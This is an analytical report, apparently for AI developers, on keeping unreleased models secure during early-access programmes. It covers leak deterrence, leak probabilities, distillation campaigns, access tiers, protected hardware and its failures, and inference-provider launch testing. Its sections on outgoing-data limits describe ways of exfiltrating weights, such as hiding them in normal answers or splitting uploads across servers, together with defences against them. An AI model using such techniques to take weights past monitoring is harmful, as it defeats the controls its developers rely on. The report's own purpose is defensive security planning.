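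The sums can be much larger. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that a software engineer used Google's confidential business information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket. The allegation is unproven and concerns search data, but anyone at a partner firm who knows a model's launch date could place a similar bet. The developer would also find such a bet harder to notice than a torrent, because the information need not become public.

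### When the threat of a penalty works

Economists usually describe deterrence with a simple condition. A person who weighs up costs and benefits will not leak if

*q* × *F* > *G*

where *q* is the probability that somebody identifies the leaker, *F* is the penalty that follows and *G* is what the leaker gains. All three have to be in the same units, so a person's desire for attention or revenge has to count as if it were money. It is also the leaker's own estimate of *q* that matters. A developer with an excellent method of tracing copies deters nobody if the recipients have never heard of it.

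Suppose a provider would lose $10 million of business if a developer caught it leaking, and the chance of being caught is 50%. Its expected penalty is $5 million. It would gain almost nothing by leaking a model it will soon be selling anyway, so the expected penalty far exceeds the gain.

One of its employees, if caught, would lose a job and perhaps $100,000 in earnings. The developer may be able to trace a copy to the firm but not to the person who made it, so the employee might see only a 5% chance of being caught. The expected penalty would then be $5,000, and a bet that pays $13,000 would be worth making unless the employee expected at least a 13% chance of being caught. The $13,000 is what the four Polymarket accounts made between them, and the other inputs are invented.

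Raising the employee's penalty helps only up to a point, because a person's wealth limits how much a financial penalty can deter (Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials). Threatening an employee with $50 million in damages deters little more than threatening bankruptcy. The threat of prison deters more, but only the state can imprison someone, and many leaks will not be crimes or will not interest a prosecutor. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, asked whether society should punish employees at all when their company is already liable. One argument for relying on the company is that a firm facing a heavy penalty will supervise its own staff, which it can usually do better than an outsider.

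The developer's threat to penalise a firm affects the firm's employees only through what the firm does in response. A firm with a lot at stake can tell its staff about the restrictions, keep the file on a few machines and record who opens it. These measures raise *q* or make leaking more difficult. If the firm just signs the agreement and files it away, the size of its penalty makes no difference to its employees. A developer choosing between two partners should therefore give more weight to how each one controls its staff than to its size or reputation.

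The condition also describes some leakers poorly. A careless employee who leaves a link open has not weighed a gain against a penalty, although the threat of a penalty might have encouraged more care. For protesters such as the Sora artists, raising *F* can also raise *G*. Paying such testers properly, or letting them criticise the product, is probably a better way to prevent leaks than threatening them.

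### How the risk grows with the number of people

If each person independently has the same chance *p* of leaking, the chance that at least one of *n* people leaks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.1% over the whole programme, that chance is about 4% for a group of 40 and about 26% for a group of 300. The 0.1% is illustrative, since nobody has published a measured rate for people with access to unreleased models.

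The nearest evidence comes from government secrets. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) examines three scandals that insiders eventually exposed: the American surveillance programme PRISM; the Tuskegee experiment, in which doctors left men with syphilis untreated; and unsound forensic work at the FBI. For each, Grimes estimated each person's yearly chance of leaking from the largest plausible number of people who knew and the number of years before exposure, assuming that exposure by then was at least 50% likely. The estimate was about 0.0004% for PRISM, with up to 30,000 people over six years, and about the same for Tuskegee. For the FBI, with about 500 people over six years, it was 0.0245%.

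| People with access | Chance of a leak if *p* = 0.1% | If *p* = 0.0245% | If *p* = 0.0004% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.2% | 0.004% |
| 40 | 4% | 1% | 0.02% |
| 300 | 26% | 7% | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 52% | 1% |

The last two columns are for a full year, but most early-access programmes last a few weeks. For a six-week programme, a rate of 0.1% per person is equivalent to about 0.9% a year, some 35 times the highest of the three estimates. The 0.1% rate might therefore be too pessimistic, although Grimes intended the estimates as lower limits and counted all of the National Security Agency's staff as if they knew about PRISM, which makes the rate per person look lower than it was. People also risk prison for leaking state secrets, but don't expect anything like that for mentioning a new chatbot to a friend. On the other hand, the sample contains only secrets that came out, and including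 well-kept ones would lower the rate. The table is useful for comparing programmes of different sizes, but not for estimating how likely a leak is.

The assumption of independence fails in several ways, which do not all change the risk in the same direction. People at one firm share its servers, habits and managers. Imagine 300 people spread evenly over ten firms, and suppose that within each firm either everybody leaks or nobody does. Each firm then has a 0.1% chance of leaking, and the chance of at least one leak falls from 26% to about 1%. Real firms are somewhere between this extreme and full independence. Shared grievances can link people's decisions in a similar way, as when the Sora artists acted as a group.

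Each person's chance of leaking can also rise with the size of the group. Someone who is one of 300 may feel harder to identify than one of 40, and may take the secret less seriously because so many others know it. If the larger group doubled each person's chance to 0.2%, the chance of at least one leak would be 45%. People also differ in what they could leak. A salesperson who knows the launch date cannot post the weights, but an administrator with a copy of the file can. It makes sense to count the people who could cause each kind of leak separately, and far fewer people ought to be able to leak the weights than the model's name.

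Finally, the formula leaves out theft by people who were never given access to the model. Their chance of success depends on how many systems hold the model and how well each firm protects them. Adding a tenth engineer to a team that already uses a secure server barely changes this risk, but adding a second firm with its own server may double it.

A developer considering one more partner should estimate how much that partner would add to the risk of a leak. If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking the model, expanding the group from 40 people to 50 raises the total risk by about one percentage point. If a leak would cost a closed-weight developer $50 million, the ten extra people have to bring benefits worth roughly $500,000. For an open-weight developer whose files will be public in a week, the same leak might cost $500,000, so the benefits would need to be worth only about $5,000. These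 amounts are invented, but because a leak costs an open-weight developer less, it can reasonably share with a long list of partners when a closed-weight developer with the same technical needs should not.

### What leaks have been worth

That loss is hard to quantify. The leaked weights of LLaMA and miqu were clearly valuable to other people. Within weeks of the LLaMA leak, hobbyists were running its smaller versions on laptops with llama.cpp, a free program by Georgi Gerganov. By then, Stanford researchers had also retrained the smallest version to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca. Hobbyists later merged miqu with other descendants of Llama 2. But Meta was already giving LLaMA to approved academics, so much of the research could have happened without the leak. Neither model came with permission for commercial use, which limited what a company could safely build on it.

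Meta was not selling LLaMA, so it had no sales to lose. It may have gained, because outsiders wrote tools for LLaMA's architecture that also worked with later Llama models. Mistral had already moved on from the model behind miqu, and the leak brought the company a lot of free publicity. No public evidence shows that either developer lost money.

Investors reacted to the stray drafts about Mythos by selling shares in American security companies that had nothing to do with the mistake. By mid-afternoon London time on 27 March 2026, the day after the story broke, CrowdStrike was down 5.4%, Palo Alto Networks 5.5%, Zscaler 5.6% and Tenable 8.3%, according to London South East, a financial news site. Fortune (2026) linked the falls to its own report that Anthropic had a model with exceptional hacking ability.

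The link is plausible, but the leak may not have been the only cause. XTB's *Anthropic leak and a cybersecurity sell-off* (2026), a broker's comment from that afternoon, partly attributes the fall to Claude Code Security, a tool that Anthropic had announced openly in February. That announcement had set off a larger fall, with CrowdStrike losing nearly 17% in the next four days, according to Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026). Investors in security companies were evidently reacting to Anthropic's products whether the news was official or not, so the leak may mainly have brought the reaction forward. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares at the time, and no comparable figure exists for its own loss, if it had one. The episode does add to individuals' incentives, because anyone who read the drafts early could have bet on those shares falling, though there is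 no evidence that anybody did.

People also resell access to AI models. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* describes an investigation by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab. Sellers in China pass customers' requests to Claude through networks of accounts and charge as little as 10% of Anthropic's price. They keep their costs down with free trial credits, shared subscriptions and stolen credit cards. Several developers told Qian that the cheap access was only meant to attract customers, and that the real business was collecting customers' prompts and the model's answers to sell as training data.

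These sellers offer released models, so their prices are not evidence of what early access would sell for. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security audited 17 such services and found that many substituted other models for the advertised ones. One product sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical benchmark, while the real model scored nearly 84%. A developer that hears someone is reselling its unreleased model, as Anthropic reportedly did with Oceanus, should first check that the seller really has it.

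The strongest evidence that rivals want the newest model as early as possible comes from distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of training their own models on Claude's outputs. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

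A rival that switches that quickly after a release would presumably start before one if it could. It might not need many accounts. A single stolen login sending one request every eight seconds for two weeks, about as long as the outsiders are known to have used Mythos, would produce around 150,000 exchanges, as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. Such steady traffic from one tester ought to be easy to spot if the developer checks the volume of requests as well as their content.

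None of this proves that a leak has ever helped a rival in this way. The campaigns involved models that Anthropic was already selling, and the Mythos group apparently built websites. Anthropic also has an interest in how people see the problem, since it uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips, and it gave no estimate of lost sales. But a developer can reasonably conclude from the figures that some competitors consider outputs alone worth a large, organised effort, so an early-access programme gives its members something a rival would pay for even if it shares no weights.

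### Models that stay unreleased

All of these estimates assume that the secret will be short-lived. But developers increasingly hold models, such as Mythos Preview, that they may never release in full. NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'*, summarising Axios reporting, says that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models well ahead of their public ones, and that their researchers disagree about whether to offer the strongest systems to a limited group of users or keep them inside the company. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, drawing on the same reporting, mentions an unreleased research version of Claude that helped a mathematician present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

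Access to a withheld model is worth more when the model can do things that no public model can. The advantage also lasts longer, because the customer keeps it until somebody releases an equivalent, whereas testing an ordinary model a week early gives only a week's lead. Individuals with access are therefore more tempted to leak and have longer to do so. If 300 people each have a 0.1% chance of leaking during a six-week programme, the chance of at least one leak is 26%. If they keep their access for ten such periods at the same risk, it rises to 95%.

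But the value of access depends on the gap between the best withheld model and the best one anyone can use, not on how many models are withheld. This gap closes as competitors catch up. MiniMax's quick switch suggests that rivals lose interest in older models once a better one is available, so a developer with five withheld models may have only one worth stealing. The number of models in partners' hands could also stay small while the total grows, and models that never leave the company's own systems have no outside users to leak them.

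Withholding probably raises the value of access to the few most advanced models, although no reliable price for such access is public. A developer that offers a withheld model to partners would do better to give each person access for a fixed period, and make them justify an extension, than to treat the programme as a longer version of launch testing. The risk keeps accumulating for as long as people's accounts stay open, even if they have stopped using them.

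## Choosing the form of access

The most important choice in sharing a model is where the weights are kept and who controls the machine that runs them, because this determines what a recipient could take and whether the developer could get it back. A sensible default is the least exposed form of access that still lets the recipient do the job. For example, a law firm testing a model on contracts does not need the weights, but an engineer adapting an inference engine to a new architecture can do little without them.

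The table lists five forms of access in order of how close outsiders get to the weights.

| Form of access | What recipients can test | What can leak | What the developer can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous public preview | The model's answers, on any task they like | Outputs, in any quantity; the developer's identity | All further use |
| Private API | The model's answers and speed in their own products | Outputs; logins; the model's name and abilities | Any account, at any time |
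| Model in a partner's cloud, under the developer's control | The same, within the cloud service they already use | The same, plus the weights if an insider or intruder reaches the machines | Accounts, and the hosted copy if the cloud company cooperates |
| Weights inside protected hardware | Speed and reliability on the partner's own machines, using approved software | Outputs, plus the weights if the protection fails | The decryption key, from the next restart |
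| Plain copy of the weights | Everything, including changes to the model and the engine | Everything | Only the legal permission |

### Anonymous previews

A developer can avoid NDAs by putting a model online under an invented name and letting anyone use it. Users have little to reveal because they do not know whose model it is.

On 20 August 2026, a free model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to models run by many companies, and in OpenCode, an open-source coding tool. Six days later the Chinese developer Z.ai confirmed that the model was its GLM-5.3-Flash and published the weights. By then Ox Alpha had processed about 23 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, 2.3 times as many as any earlier launch there, according to News Anyway's *Z.ai Ox Alpha Model's Secret Run Breaks OpenRouter Records* (2026). A list of invited testers could not have produced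 close to that volume. NDTV Profit's *Mystery Solved* reports that Z.ai wanted to test the system and collect feedback. Z.ai ran all the traffic on Chinese chips, so it presumably also learned how its servers handled a heavy load. The publicity may also have helped the company, whose shares rose more than 12% in the next trading session.

Within three days, a developer known as unclecode had sent Ox Alpha nine technical probes and compared the responses with those of known models. Six matched Z.ai's GLM-5.3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026). Unclecode warned that this proved only shared infrastructure, and other people suspected Xiaomi or Microsoft. But Z.ai had previewed an earlier model anonymously, as "Pony Alpha", and a developer that does this repeatedly becomes easier to guess. A developer should expect an anonymous preview to hide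 its name for days rather than months.

Users get free access but do not know who keeps their data. In *A free AI model is winning over developers*, Constantin (2026) considered this more important than the model's identity. According to OpenRouter's page for Ox Alpha, the unnamed provider retained prompts and answers but did not train on them. However, OpenRouter's broader terms for anonymous previews allowed training, and OpenCode advertised that the provider retained nothing. Users could not check any of this. SiliconANGLE also notes that the US Commerce Department put Z.ai, under its former name Zhipu AI, on a trade blacklist in January 2025. Some American companies may therefore have sent their code to a firm they would have avoided had they known its name.

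An anonymous preview suits an open-weight developer in the last week before launch. It is riskier for a closed-weight developer, because rivals can collect as many outputs as they like for distillation. It is far too risky for a model as dangerous as Mythos, because nobody vets the users. It also doesn't help chipmakers and inference providers that need to run the model on their own machines.

### Private APIs and how to control them

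A private API admits only people the developer has chosen. The first control is to give each person a named account and check on every request that the account may use the requested model. If a team shares one login, the developer cannot tell its members apart or remove one without removing them all. Programs that use the API identify themselves with a key, a long secret string that works like a password.

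People leak keys easily. An employee of xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, left one in public code on GitHub, as KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) describes. The key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models, including unreleased versions of Grok. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for such secrets, alerted the employee on 2 March 2025. The key still worked on 30 April, although xAI could have cancelled it at any time.

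Short-lived credentials don't depend on somebody remembering. The server issues a key that expires after, for example, an hour, and the user's software must log in again to get a new one. An expired key found in old code is therefore useless. Expiry shortens a leak but doesn't prevent one. KrebsOnSecurity's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) reports that in 2024 researchers at Permiso Security deliberately published a key to their own Amazon cloud account, and somebody began using it within minutes to run a sex-chat service. In two days the key was used for more than 75,000 successful requests. The developer should therefore also limit each key to the models its owner needs, which would have made xAI's mistake much less serious.

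A developer can make a model harder to find by giving it a long random address instead of one that follows a naming pattern. Nobody can guess such an address, but it will appear in users' code and screenshots, so it can only supplement the permission check.

Usage logs record which account used which model, when, from where and how heavily, and may also include the prompts and answers. Permiso set its bait because the companies whose accounts it had investigated could not see what the intruders had done, since Amazon's service did not log prompts and answers by default. Many customers prefer not to have them logged. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected its decision to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days to be unpopular. Full logs are easier to justify in an early-access programme, because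 testers can agree to them before they start. Even a log without prompts and answers would often reveal a shared login.

The developer can also require two people to approve any sensitive step, such as opening a model to a new account or copying the weights. The system blocks an employee's request until a second authorised person approves it. Anthropic lists this among the measures that protect its weights against non-state attackers. A single bribed or careless employee then can't take such a step alone, though the control does little if the second person approves every request without checking it.

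Some of these controls would not have helped in the Mythos case, in which outsiders used a contractor's credentials and guessed the model's web address. They based the guess on the format of Anthropic's other addresses, according to Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026). A random address would probably have stopped them, but a working authorisation check would have been more reliable.

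If the contractor's employee was entitled to use Mythos and lent out the login, however, that check would have let every request through. Anthropic would have needed to notice the sharing, for example from logs of one account in use in several places at once. Short-lived credentials would have done little, since a current employee can log in again whenever they expire. They would have helped more if each login also required a physical device, because the employee would have had to hand that over too. Two-person approval would have mattered only if a staff member had specifically granted the contractor access to Mythos, and no report describes such a decision. Limits on outgoing data would have made no difference, because the group used the model without taking the weights.

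### Models in a partner's cloud

A developer can also place its model on a cloud company's machines, where customers reach it through an account they already have. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, offers Anthropic's models this way. The controls on a private API still apply, but the cloud company's staff might also be able to reach the weights.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a set of safety promises that become stricter as its models become more capable. The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic had committed itself to withstand corporate espionage teams at the companies that host its weights, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and that it probably could not do so. This is a judgement about what such a team could achieve, and no theft of this kind is publicly known. As with other partner firms, the more realistic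 danger may be a single employee, so before sending any weights the developer should ask who can log in to the machines and whether one person can do so alone.

### Limits on outgoing data

Model files are far larger than the answers a model gives, so a developer can cap the speed at which data leaves the machines that hold the weights and still let answers through. Anthropic has introduced preliminary limits of this kind so that its security systems can spot and block unusually large outflows of data.

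Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, shows how much time a limit can buy. Its file takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. That is 12.48 trillion bits, and the copying time is the number of bits divided by the speed of the connection:

- At 1 gigabit per second, 12.48 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 12,480 seconds, or about 3.5 hours.
- At 10 megabits per second, 12.48 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 1,248,000 seconds, or about 14 days.

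A thief could copy K3 overnight over the faster connection. Over the slower one, at 10 megabits per second, copying it would take about two weeks, giving the security team time to notice a steady stream of data. The slower connection can still carry a fair amount of legitimate work. If a token takes up about four bytes of text, 10 megabits per second is enough for roughly 300,000 tokens per second, though real services add formatting that reduces this. A small test programme could manage with much less. At 1 megabit per second, copying K3 would take 144 days, longer than most early-access programmes last.

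*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes a stricter version, a cap on the total data the servers may ever send out. If the cap were smaller than the model file, an attacker who fully controlled the servers still could not extract all the weights over the network. The cap is more practical when the service has less legitimate output to send, so it should be easier to use for a short test than for a popular product.

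The limit protects smaller models much less. A model with 70 billion weights at 4 bits each is a 35-gigabyte file, which would cross the 10-megabit connection in under eight hours. A thief could also compress a large model further. K3's file already averages about 4.5 bits per weight, and cutting this to 2 bits would shorten the theft from 14 days to between six and seven, though it would reduce the model's quality somewhat. The limit also has to cover all the machines together. If ten servers each held a copy and could each send 10 megabits per second, an intruder could take a tenth of the file from each and finish in a day and a half.

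The limit does not stop every leak. An insider can carry a disk out, and a configuration file is small enough to get through almost instantly. Unauthorised users and rivals collecting outputs for distillation need only the ordinary answers that the limit is meant to allow.

An intruder who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights inside normal-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a defence against this. The same model given the same prompt can produce slightly different results for harmless technical reasons, so the method estimates the normal variation and flags answers outside it. On a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, it slowed the hidden theft more than 200-fold while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of cases. The same slowdown would turn K3's 14 days into nearly eight years, but the tests covered only models with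 3 to 30 billion weights.

### Protected hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed-off part of a computer designed to keep even the computer's operator from seeing inside. It could let a partner run a model on its own machines without being able to read the weights.

The developer first sends the partner an encrypted model file. The partner then starts a protected virtual machine, a software-defined computer inside the real one. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the partner's operating system never receives. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how recent NVIDIA hardware extends this protection to the AI chips and the links between them.

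The next step is attestation, a hardware-signed statement of what code is running. The hardware computes a short digest of the software it has loaded and signs the digest with a key that traces back to the chipmaker. The developer's server compares this digest with that of the software the developer approved. If the two match, the server sends the decryption key over a connection that ends inside the protected machine. If the partner has altered the inference engine to save a copy of the weights, the digests will differ and the server will withhold the key.

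The encrypted file is useless to a thief without the key, and the developer can end the arrangement by no longer issuing the key. A machine that is already running the model still has the decrypted weights in memory, so the approved software should shut itself down after a fixed time.

Estimates of how much confidential computing slows a model vary. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) reports a 4–8% loss of throughput (tokens produced per second) on NVIDIA's H100 chip, with smaller losses for larger workloads. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports larger losses on the same type of chip. One model slowed from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second (15%) and another from 994 to 820 (17%). The paper gives these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides them by the slower speed. Users also waited 22–28% longer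 for the first token. The paper suggests 15–25% spare capacity as a starting point.

On the newer B200 chip, Asad and Grunseid measured a performance loss of about 1–3% with well-configured software, but 30–40% with standard settings. The processor sends instructions to the AI chip through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds to each one. In a test that sent about 181 instructions for each step of text generation, the protected version took 2.4 times as long. When the software bundled the whole step into one submission, the difference shrank to 4%. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, but their explanation helps show why studies disagree. For an early-access programme with few users, even a 20% loss hardly matters.

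The more serious drawback is that protected hardware makes it harder for partners to profile and change the software. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiling tool, which engineers use to see where a program spends its time, disables much of its tracing in protected mode to avoid revealing what is in memory. Every change to the inference engine also changes the digest and needs the developer's approval. Protected hardware therefore suits an inference provider checking a finished setup much better than a chipmaker's engineers who are still tuning the software.

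### How the protection has failed

In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a small device placed between a computer's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the attack works because current processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address the same way every time, so an attacker who watches the encrypted traffic for long enough can work out secrets from the repetitions. A related attack, Battering RAM, makes several addresses point to the same place in memory.

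The parts for TEE.fail cost under $1,000, and the attacker has to solder the device in place, according to SecurityWeek. The attack can extract the keys that sign attestations. A dishonest partner could use such a key to sign a false statement that approved software was running in a protected machine, then receive the decryption key and read the weights.

*TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centres resist these attacks better because outsiders cannot easily reach the machines. But an inference provider's own technicians already have access to the building, and Intel (2025) treats physical attacks of this kind as outside the scope of its protection. A developer that does not trust the partner with a plain copy should therefore also ask who can open the server cases.

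*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. Other security keys derive from that secret, so the developer should refuse to send its key to processors with known flaws of this kind.

Misconfigured software may be the more common problem. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) examines two breaches at companies that sell inference inside protected hardware. At Phala, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, an attacker ran malicious code through the inference engine SGLang between 6 and 8 November 2026. SGLang's internal command for loading new weights can also run code, and NEAR AI had not set a password for it. A second fault, in the company's own software, let an outside request reach the engine.

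Attestation could not have prevented the NEAR AI breach, because the flaw was in the approved code. Anyone who can run code inside the protected machine can probably read the decrypted weights. Volunteer reviewers had pointed out the missing password in August but did not discover the full attack. Miller, whose review of another service had missed a serious flaw, knows of only one professional audit of the software underlying these services. A developer that relies on protected hardware should pay for an audit of the exact software it approves and remove functions the partner does not need.

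### Plain copies

Some partners will still need a plain copy so that their engineers can change the engine, measure every operation and try different kinds of quantisation. But the developer cannot confirm afterwards that the partner has deleted every copy.

Recent evidence about inference providers' security is discouraging, although it concerns customers' prompts, not model weights. From July to November 2026, the security company Dragos sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing fake passwords, keys and web links. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use these, so any attempt showed that somebody had read the prompt. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that data from at least three providers reached people who misused it. These people stole a couple of hundred Amazon keys, tested some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of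 requests. Several resellers could also read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools.

OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew the "zero data retention" label from 125 of the services it lists, in some cases only as a precaution, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*. The label is supposed to mean that a provider does not store users' data. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos named the three providers, but Miller says they appear to be AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala.

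No report of the experiment mentions stolen weights. An intruder can read prompts in a monitoring dashboard or a log without reaching the model file, which a provider may guard more carefully. But a company that failed for months to notice outsiders reading its customers' prompts is a poor choice to hold an unreleased model's weights. Before sharing anything, a developer can run the same test by sending a candidate provider prompts that contain unique fake keys and waiting a few weeks to see whether anyone uses them. A used key would be a good reason to offer that provider no more than an API, though a clean result would not prove that the weights will be safe.

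## Preparing inference providers for an open-weight launch

Inference providers need an open-weight model before launch because they cannot serve it well with the weights alone. The inference engine needs code for the model's architecture, and the software around the engine has to format conversations exactly as the developer did in training. If nobody has written and tested this code by launch day, the model may run slowly, give worse answers or not run at all.

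### Why new architectures need new code

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was unusually hard to support. With a conventional model, the inference engine stores a small record of every token it processes. Prefix caching lets the engine reuse those records when a later request starts with the same text, as each new turn of a long conversation does, so it only has to process the new part.

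LMSYS, the group behind SGLang, says in its announcement *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) that 24 of K3's layers broadly work this way and 69 do not. Each of the 69 keeps one fixed-size block of numbers and overwrites it with every token. To resume where a shared passage ends, the engine needs a copy of the block from exactly that point, and saving a copy after every token would soon fill memory.

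Engineers at vLLM and Moonshot therefore redesigned vLLM's caching. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the engine now saves copies only where a later request is likely to resume, such as at the end of a prompt. Reusing saved work makes a large difference for long prompts. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, an account by the inference provider Umans of its own launch, reports that K3 took 151 seconds to start answering a prompt of just over a million tokens, but two seconds for a follow-up that reused the saved work.

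Developers also have to write some of this code separately for each type of chip. When Thinking Machines Lab released its Inkling model in July 2026, vLLM could run it on NVIDIA's chips but not on AMD's, because nobody had finished the AMD code for Inkling's new way of tracking the positions of words.

### Why the same weights perform differently

Many faults are harder to notice than a model that fails to start. They come from the frontend, the software that prepares a user's request for the engine and interprets the output. The frontend applies the chat template, which turns a conversation into tokens in the exact format the model was trained on, including markers that show who is speaking. It also recognises tool calls, the structured requests a model makes to use other programs, such as a search engine. A misplaced marker or a misread tool call makes the model look less capable than it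 is.

Baseten's *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3* attributes most quality problems in hosted models to the frontend, not to quantisation, which people usually blame. It gives no figures, but the best-known comparison of providers partly supports the claim.

In August 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model, on several hosts using the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, recorded each host's median score from 32 runs, then the updated scores five days later. A blank cell means the host was not in that chart.

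| Host | Reported 15 August 2025 | Reported 20 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Deepinfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Novita, Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | |

The competition has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. A typical run on Azure got 24 right, compared with 28 on the best hosts. Microsoft had been using an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort. Its engineers fixed this within days. Amazon had not explained its lower score when Willison wrote, and its later drop of one question may be due to chance. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, so its result does suggest that extreme compression can seriously harm performance.

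OpenAI warned developers at launch that correctness varied between providers (Durner, *OpenAI GPT-OSS open weights model released*). Azure and Amazon were among OpenAI's pre-launch partners, so early access was not enough to prevent these problems. The choice of host can also affect safety results. Durner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* reported differences of 10 percentage points or more in some security tests of the smaller gpt-oss model.

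Moonshot had similar trouble with its earlier Kimi K2 models. Users reported odd benchmark scores, and according to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many came from wrong settings for how randomly the model picks its next token. Moonshot then found subtler differences between its own API and other companies' services, which it described as widespread. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer compares Moonshot's API with the same model running on vLLM. Across 4,000 test requests, the API made 1,286 tool calls, all correctly formatted. The engineer called vLLM's initial performance "broken".

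Moonshot now publishes a set of six tests, the Kimi Vendor Verifier. A provider must pass the first, which checks that it enforces the right settings, before taking the others. Those cover reading images, tool calls, programming and long chains of reasoning. Long reasoning can reveal caching and quantisation faults that short tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, so a provider can repeat it several times before a launch. Moonshot also gives providers early access to test models so they can find faults before users do.

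Newer figures are better, but most come from companies that serve the models or write the engines. Umans ran 44 tool-call checks on K3, which passed all of them on vLLM and 42 on SGLang. Both failures occurred because K3 included an optional detail that the test expected it to leave out. Inkling on vLLM closely matched the reference version except on the longest texts, where it found a planted fact in 78 of 110 attempts, compared with 89 for the reference. The vLLM team attributed this gap to variation between runs, which is plausible given its size. Fireworks AI advertises numerical limits on how far a served model may differ from an unquantised copy, and also compares the served model with the developer's own API. A developer can ask its other partners to do the same.

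### What vLLM promises developers

vLLM's collaboration policy is a public account of how one important recipient handles unreleased models. A developer who wants help with a new architecture first contacts the project's leaders. The vLLM team then learns the design, chooses which specialists to involve and plans which features to support.

Next, the team sets up a private Slack channel and a private copy of the vLLM code, and the developer can invite other people to both. Cloud companies, inference providers and chipmakers often work with both the vLLM team and the developer on a release, so the team also arranges three-way discussions or, with permission, talks to these companies directly.

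vLLM's maintainers promise not to reveal a model's architecture, its release date or the fact that a release is coming. They keep the weights on secured servers and delete them, along with other pre-release files, when the developer asks.

These promises are useful but incomplete. The team includes every committer, meaning everyone with permission to change the project's code. vLLM lets a developer exclude particular people but advises against it, because losing their expertise could delay the release. The policy does not list the number of committers or their employers. Contributors to an open-source project often work for different companies, possibly including a rival of the developer or of one of its partners, so a developer should ask for a list of names and employers before sending anything.

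The promise of silence is also limited to public disclosure, so a committer who privately told an employer about a new model might not break it. The policy doesn't mention individual signatures or a penalty, so a developer that wants either will need a separate agreement.

vLLM says it "can work with security reviews and testing without certification". This seems to mean that a developer may inspect vLLM's security but should not expect a formal certificate. Fireworks advertises several certifications, including SOC 2 Type II, for which an outside auditor examines a company's controls over a period of time. A developer may learn more from directly inspecting the server that will hold the weights than from a general certificate, but has to do the inspection itself.

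The policy provides for deletion only on request, with no deadline or proof. This matters more for earlier checkpoints that the developer never intends to publish than for the final weights of an open model. The developer should ask for these checkpoints to be deleted as soon as the team has a newer version.

### The Kimi K3 launch

Moonshot AI announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and made it available through its own apps and API the same day. In *Kimi K3* (2026), it promised to publish the weights by 27 July and said it was working with inference partners and open-source maintainers on the technical details.

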